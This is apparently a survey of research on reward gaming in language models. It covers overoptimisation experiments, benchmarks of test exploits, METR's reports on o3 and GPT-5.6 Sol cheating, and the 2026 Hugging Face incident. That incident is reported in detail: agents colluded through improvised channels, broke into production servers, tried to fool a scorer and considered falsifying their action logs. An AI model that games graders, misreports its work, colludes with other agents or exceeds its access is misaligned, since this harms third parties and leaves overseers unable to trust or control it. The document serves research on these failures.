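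This is close to a controlled test of motive, because the model gets the same request with and without a grader. It is clearer evidence of reward-seeking than the 2025 experiment, where the model's misbehaviour went well beyond graded tasks. The reason the two models turned out so differently is unclear, because they had different starting points and training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

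Hacker-Opus also comes closer than the o3 checkpoints to meeting Turner's criteria, because it was willing to alter its reward and had learned its behaviour through RL. But this willingness does not show that it would usually choose the reward signal over completing a task. Turner's stricter prediction has not yet been refuted either. Hacker-Opus, like other large language models, learned from human text before RL, so its idea of how a cheating AI behaves could have come from that text.

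Because the model behaved well elsewhere, Qi and colleagues concluded that standard alignment tests would hardly have revealed that anything was wrong with it.

### Whether good character survives

Turner's rubbish-collecting robot avoids its reward button to keep its values from changing. If language models worked this way, teaching them good values before RL might protect them from learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested something similar with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model Redwood used.

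The researchers wrote a constitution with five rules. Three required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for America and for six cheeses. The original model did not have these preferences, so they made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The researchers trained the model on documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well its answers fitted the constitution. After this training, the model almost always chose the preferred cheese.

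Next, Khursheed and colleagues trained both the original model and the character-trained versions with RL in programming environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent. The character-trained models learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce their cheating.

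Part of the reason may be that character training had not stopped the models from cheating. Before the new RL began, they already cheated about as often as the original model on another set of impossible problems. RL strengthens only what a model actually does, so a rule protects a model only if it prevents the first few violations. Unlike Turner's robot, which is safe because it never presses the button, these models already cheated sometimes, so RL could strengthen the cheating.

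The training did have some lasting effect. On written tasks unlike the programming environments, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful", the character-trained models still gamed the score less than the original model. But automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the programming problems.

In a related experiment on the rule about harm, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering dangerous requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of RL, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of these requests, up from 8 percent, while the character-trained models did so for 60 percent. After 120 steps, the rates differed little. The character-trained models argued before 92 percent of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is only a small weapon. The original model argued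 like this before 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary technical problem.

These arguments may not show that the models were still guided by their rules. Models trained without the rule against harm were slowed about as much as models trained with it, so that rule was probably not what slowed the others. Giving reasons for the rules also made little difference. The models may have learned to mention their rules without learning to act on them.

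The study shows that RL can override one kind of character training in a small model when the reward directly opposes it. It does not show that the models were seeking reward, because Khursheed and colleagues did not change what the models believed about their graders. A model that had only learned a habit of cheating would have produced the same results.

### Which pressures spread a habit

RL can even spread habits that do nothing to earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, the equation is

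change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average of *w*)

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In RL, a model's possible responses take the place of individuals, and *w* measures how much training increases the probability of each response relative to the others.

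Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its responses, and that those responses pass the tests 60 percent of the time, while the rest pass 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that each training step doubles the probability of passing responses relative to failing ones, so *w* is 2 for a passing response and 1 for a failing one. The average of *w* is then 1.6 for responses in which the model thinks about the grader and 1.5 for the rest. After one step, the model thinks about the grader in only 10.6 percent of its responses. But if the pass rates stay the same, it does so in about 74 percent after 50 steps.

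The equation requires only that thinking about the grader correlate with passing, so the habit can spread even if it doesn't help the model pass. For example, longer reasoning might help the model pass and also happen to mention graders more often. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In language models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely matched the changes they observed.

The equation also helps explain why reward-seeking may be hard to remove. When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks reward can earn as much as one that shares the developers' aims. When they do earn the same amount, the covariance is zero, so training favours neither.

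In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several RL pipelines. They hope that developers who know which pressure spreads a bad trait can deal with the cause. For example, if reward-seeking grew in OpenAI's o3 because it earned extra reward from flawed graders, better graders should slow it down, but they might make little difference if it merely accompanied longer reasoning.

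## Experiments comparing reward gaming with and without reinforcement learning

Any method can go wrong when it optimises a bad proxy, but theory does not predict how often each one will. Researchers can find out by giving the same proxy to reinforcement learning (RL) and to other methods, then checking how well each achieves the goal that the proxy stands for.

### RL and selection with the same reward model

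The first careful comparison was *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. It studied how far a language model can optimise a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model replaced them and picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of these choices, optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, and checked whether the gold score rose too.

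The experiments used two optimisation methods, RL with PPO and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing from the scores.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, closely followed these formulas:

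best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the measurements and depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α represents the benefit of optimising the proxy, and β how quickly that benefit disappears as responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain by twice that distance. RL peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gain by about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these distances, both formulas give gold scores below the starting model's, with no lower limit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

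The proxy therefore failed under simple selection (best-of-n) as well as under RL. RL moved much further from the starting model for the same gain or loss in gold score, so d is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. They looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d. At first RL needed a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same rise in the gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

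A bigger difference is that RL needs much less compute to keep increasing its KL divergence from the initial policy. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 for 60,000 responses. Doubling it to 20 would take about 1.3 billion responses to every prompt. RL avoids this rapid growth because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

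The experiment used a gold model in place of human judges, so it could not measure the mistakes that human judges make. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and asked how the results depend on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the true values of responses follow a bell curve, they proved that the average gain cannot exceed

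σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot help. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises it by about 20 percent.

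This limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons to choose a response, including RL. A formula of the same shape fitted the measurements well for both best-of-n and a method that gives high-scoring responses more weight.

### Methods without a reward model or without training

Unlike best-of-n, direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a reward model. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so one can work backwards from a policy to the reward it is best for. DPO uses this to train a language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The model does not try out responses and receive scores for them.

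Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two similar methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They varied how far the models could drift from their starting point and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the permitted drift increased. When the limits were loose, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

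The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RL also fitted these results. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the match does not show that DPO resembles RL in particular. The cause of the decline may also differ. In RLHF, the policy produces new kinds of responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. DPO never scores new responses, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that leaves too much undetermined. DPO is also not fully independent of RL, since its formula comes from the RLHF objective, which it optimizes without trial and error.

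*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies gaming that occurs without any training after the reward model is finished. To see how this can happen, suppose a scorer ranks responses correctly except that the 5 percent it scores highest are worthless. Let a response's rank run from 0 to 1, and let its true value equal its rank, or 0 if the rank is above 0.95. The average true value of the highest-scoring of n responses is n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1).

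| Responses to choose from | Average rank of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

The language model is the same in every row. With four responses, there is only a 19 percent chance that at least one is worthless but highly ranked. With 100, there is almost certain to be such a response, and the program will pick it.

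Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, as selection increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem therefore allows for steady improvement, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable. Because there is at most one turning point, the best amount of selection is easy to calculate from a sample of responses. The calculation requires true scores for that sample, which may have to come from people or an expensive model. They tested small reward models trained on another model's preferences, some with deliberate errors added. True reward often rose and then fell, and stopping at the calculated point avoided the fall.

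Evolutionary search, the method that produced a radio when the goal was a timekeeping circuit, has a longer record of gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many anecdotes gathered through the field's mailing lists. Programs exploited bugs in simulations or got high scores by improving a feature the researcher did not care about. These anecdotes show that gaming does not require RL, but we can't tell from them how common it is, because people remember and send in the surprising cases.

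### Learning to game from honest answers

Best-of-n, DPO and evolution all optimise an imperfect measure. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post about a project Turner mentored, describes gaming that arose without optimising an imperfect measure.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by adding a special case. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if this meant adding special cases, and it did so in 28 percent of its responses. They sampled ten responses per problem and discarded those with special cases. After filtering with another language model and checking by hand, they had 146 examples, all honest solutions.

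Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before them. On new problems of the same kind, the model wrote special cases more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the prompts during training, the rate of special cases fell, as one would expect.

The reasoning in the examples seems to explain this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. In a few, a special case was considered and rejected. Trained without the instruction in the prompt, the model learned to bring up the tests unasked, which outweighed the effect of the honest endings. The same 146 examples also increased gaming in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, but examples that kept the instruction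 reduced it more.

The researchers agreed with commenters that the obvious next experiment was to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. They also thought their mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat, and they had tested it only on one kind of programming problem. GPT-4o-mini had already been through OpenAI's own post-training, so the experiment does not show gaming by a model that had never been trained with rewards. But the step that increased gaming was imitation of correct answers that had been scored correctly, so better scoring would not have prevented it.

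A follow-up paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the procedure. The model responds to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained on those responses as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This reduced gaming even when the training signal mistakenly rewarded it. The method resembles inoculation prompting.

### Language models take tests made for RL agents

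In some of the small grid worlds Leike and colleagues made in 2017, a visible reward guides the agent while a hidden score measures what the designers want. The two RL agents they tested learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither agent had a way to discover what the reward left out. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same tests to language models, drawing each grid in text characters.

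Absent Supervisor tests whether an agent behaves differently when it is unsupervised. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest route crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that crosses the square loses 30 points if the supervisor is present. If the supervisor is absent, the agent's visible reward is 47 but its hidden score is 17, because the hidden score always includes the penalty. Leike and colleagues compared the problem to the diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests, a case of gaming that involved no RL.

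Boat Race is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of them with arrows pointing clockwise. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square while moving clockwise, and the hidden score counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise ones. An agent can therefore earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow without making progress around the track.

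Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without any special training. The table shows average scores over episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Absent Supervisor: visible | Absent Supervisor: hidden | Boat Race: visible | Boat Race: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
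| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

They conclude that language models game these tests without any training on them. But the prompts gave the grid, the model's symbol, the four possible moves and usually a short history, without stating the goal or the reward. A model can hardly cheat at a game if it hasn't been shown the rules or the score.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained Qwen3-235B-Instruct's low hidden score in Boat Race by telling it to complete laps. The score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 but remained well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction. They infer that missing instructions are not the main problem.

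The scores support the objection more than the reply. Over 50 steps, an agent that steps on and off one arrow earns a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of 0. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a visible reward of −19.94 and a negative hidden score, so it was mostly wandering and tended to go the wrong way. Telling it the goal closed more than half of the gap with the Thinking model. The rest of the gap suggests that the Thinking model is better at working out a grid, and gaming is not needed to explain it. GPT-5-mini is a better example of gaming. In one episode it settled into the two-square loop after step 36, even though it noted in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth.

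In Absent Supervisor, an agent that always took the shortcut would average 32 points of visible reward and a hidden score of 17. GPT-5-mini scored close to this, and Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would instead avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present. In a separate test of whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an object to collect.

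### What RL changed in these tests

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with RL on the visible reward. The table gives results for the two largest of these, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The scores after training are approximate.

| Test and model | Visible before RL | Hidden before RL | Visible after RL | Hidden after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50.00 | −56.00 | 25 | 10 |
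| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.50 | −62.50 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.20 | −23.08 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.24 | −28.68 | 22 | 0 |

RL created a gap between these models' visible and hidden scores. It also raised the hidden score in every row, because the untrained models could barely play. Both changes occurred because the models learned to do something that earned reward.

In Boat Race, the trained models stepped on and off one arrow, just as the RL agent in CoastRunners had circled its lagoon. In this version, however, completing laps as intended also earns a visible reward of about 25 in 50 steps, so the loop earned no more than racing. The models found the loop first, RL reinforced it, and they had no reward incentive to switch to laps.

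In Absent Supervisor, the 7B model's scores are consistent with always taking the shortcut. That strategy earns a visible reward of only 32, but the 14B model earned 40, so it must often have gone round the square when the supervisor was present. The 15-point gap suggests that it still crossed the square when the supervisor was absent. The test was designed to detect this difference in behaviour, which appeared in the most capable of the trained models. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran out of money before this training run finished.

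Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies: giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, showing the model more of its own history, prompting it to explore, and rewarding it for varied output. When prompted to explore, the model took longer to settle on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but still did so. A strong reward for variety made its output incoherent.

Comparing these models before and after training shows what RL did to them, but it doesn't show that another method would have done better, because nobody trained the same models on the same reward without RL.

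### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared finished models on more realistic work. A model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a written task, such as cleaning data, searching server logs or making a program faster. The tasks can be solved honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task is to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task's folders, found a file containing the precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Automatic rules label such behaviour as an exploit even if the answer is correct. A manual check of 100 runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

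The most relevant of the 13 models are two from DeepSeek that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from worked examples. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

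The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. V3 produced about 2 exploits in 275 runs and R1-Zero about 38, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.1 to 2.6 percent and 10.0 to 18.5 percent respectively. Thaman also reports V3's rate for each of four families of tasks, at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. It is unclear how he calculated these rates, because each family has only about 70 runs and a single exploit would put the rate above 1 percent. The overall figures are therefore a better guide.

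The two models differ in more than RL, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero was not trained on the worked examples that showed V3 how to do a task properly, which may be why it cheats more. It also reasons at length before acting, which gives it more opportunity to notice a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with both examples and RL, could have helped to separate these explanations, but the benchmark does not include it.

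Other companies' models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9 percent of runs and o3 in 11.8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6 percent. Thaman describes the second model in each pair as relying more on RL for reasoning. Anthropic's models fit the pattern less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9 percent, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had none. Thaman describes RL as only part of a broader training process for the later model, but Anthropic may simply have become better at preventing exploits. Evidently, a model can be trained with RL and still have a low rate.

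All 13 models used more exploits when Thaman made the tasks harder, with larger files and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. V3's rate rose from 0.6 to 3.9 percent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, although an increase that small could be chance. A model that looks honest on easy tasks may therefore behave less honestly on harder ones, even if its training did not centre on RL.

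### Hardening the environment

Thaman also tested whether improving the environment, without changing the models, could prevent exploits. His ordinary environment followed common practice by leaving grading scripts and other useful files where the model could read them. He added four protections, first separately and then together. The table shows average exploit rates across models and tasks.

| Protection | Exploit rate | Reduction |
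|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Removing files the task does not need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Checking that each step really happened | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Grading outside the model's reach, with strict rules for output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If the protections had worked independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3 percent. The actual rate was lower, so the protections seem to cover somewhat different exploits. The models still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, down from 83.2 percent. In the log-searching task, o3 did the work honestly once the file of answers was gone.

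Developers can apply these measures to any model, however it was made. They help most against gaming that depends on a flaw in the environment, and less when the score itself measures the wrong thing. For example, protecting folders would not stop an agent from circling in Boat Race, because circling is allowed by the rules. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. His rates also include only the exploits that his detection rules can catch.

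### What RL adds

Best-of-n selection can find a response that fools a scorer, but it doesn't change the model. Imitation does change the model, as the experiment with honest answers showed, but it can only pass on tendencies already present in the examples. RL both searches for high-scoring behaviour and trains the model on what it finds, so a model can learn an exploit that nobody demonstrated and use it later when it earns no reward. This would explain how R1-Zero could learn a general habit of taking shortcuts, and it fits the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training.

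Like RL, evolutionary search both searches for high-scoring behavior and stores what it finds, and it too has a long history of gaming. The combination may therefore matter more than the algorithm. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a pretrained model in the same flawed environments, one with RL and the other by repeatedly imitating its own highest-scoring attempts, then compare how often they cheat once they reach equal scores. Gao and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared RL with best-of-n at equal proxy scores, but best-of-n stores nothing, and their models answered single prompts instead of working through long tasks with tools.

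## Reward gaming observed in leading AI systems

Experiments show what reinforcement learning (RL) can do under conditions that researchers choose. Since 2025, evaluators and developers have also reported how often the most capable models game tasks not designed to provoke reward gaming.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6

In 2025, METR found OpenAI's o3 tampering with the scorers and also tested whether different instructions would stop the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reprints the results.

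| Instruction | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the work against Alzheimer's | 70% |

The rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 runs for each wording. That is too few to show that any wording helped or hurt, but none came close to stopping the cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. The table supports this, since a model that had merely misunderstood the task should have changed its behaviour when told not to take the shortcut.

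Similar reports followed in 2026. In March, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and searched online for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

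For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. In some apparently successful runs on very long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

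In June, cheating spoiled METR's attempt to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

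| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), as R&D World reported.

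METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

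Flawed rewards also affect products. In April, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. It had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained later models on their answers. As in the boat race, training reinforced whatever scored well, and this explanation does not require the models to have thought about a grader.

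### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

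The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

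OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a service for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

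### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking the software. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI was not using.

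Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking there for other runs of the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasons stated in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

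| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of these agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other runs. OpenAI instead says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts overlap, since most of the agents had both aims, and Wijk and colleagues note that an agent could seek records of other runs for either purpose.

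The percentages are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. But they have other evidence for their main conclusion. They estimate that most activity on the message board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack went into projects to fool the scorer. The agents were acting on beliefs about what their grader would accept, which fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking.

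A desire for a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. One let other agents persuade it to end its run early with a very large budget left, though it believed the scorer would reject its work anyway and so expected to lose little by stopping. Agents also shared discoveries freely when this could not improve their own scores, and they often wrote of wanting to help their "peers" or the "collective".

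Training may have contributed to this. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It later found that in rare cases agents had learned during training to cooperate through improvised channels, even when the tool was off, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then decided to continue. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

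At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though they could not rule out having missed stronger ones.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The July runs were an evaluation, so they cannot directly show how the agents learned this behaviour, and the independent investigation did not cover that question. But OpenAI reviewed the RL runs that had produced the models and found similar behaviour there.

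In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no feature for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Such tasks were sometimes impossible by accident, because something in the environment was broken or missing.

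OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents also probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as training went on, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between them rose sharply. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that a good agent should sometimes look for shortcuts, so deciding which ones to punish can be difficult.

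This is the most direct evidence that RL encouraged the behaviour seen in July, because OpenAI could identify actions in which a model had cheated and earned reward. It does not measure how much of the increase came from those rewards. Models also become more capable during RL, so they can find exploits that earlier versions would have missed.

The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its products. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. It does show what the underlying models would do without those safeguards, and companies run models this way whenever they test the limits of the models' abilities.

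On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it would intervene in future RL runs once unsafe behaviour passed set severity thresholds. It also promised to train models so that they exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders less often, to use more reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour, and to monitor the models' reasoning during training.

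### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts of its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that a misconfigured environment had let the models reach the internet, and that the company had deliberately run them without cyber safeguards.

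Unauthorised access can occur without reward gaming. These cases are public because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. A company that does neither will appear to have better-behaved models, so counts of public incidents are a bad way to compare developers.

Outside investigators depend on companies too. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the independent report, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by its conclusions.

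### Searching for answers that are not there

OpenAI's training records suggest that models learn to look for leaked answers because looking has worked before. If so, they might keep looking even when there is nothing to find. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested this on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

Gui used 20 programming tasks based on past changes to three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The real solution to each task is public, but Gui removed it from the test environment and blocked internet access. The models could read files but not change them. Each model attempted each task three times.

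Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway. The models typically tried to solve the problem themselves first and began searching when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted material, and finally searched the rest of the computer. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easier ones. Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut" acquired in RL environments that leak answers, not a sign of intelligence.

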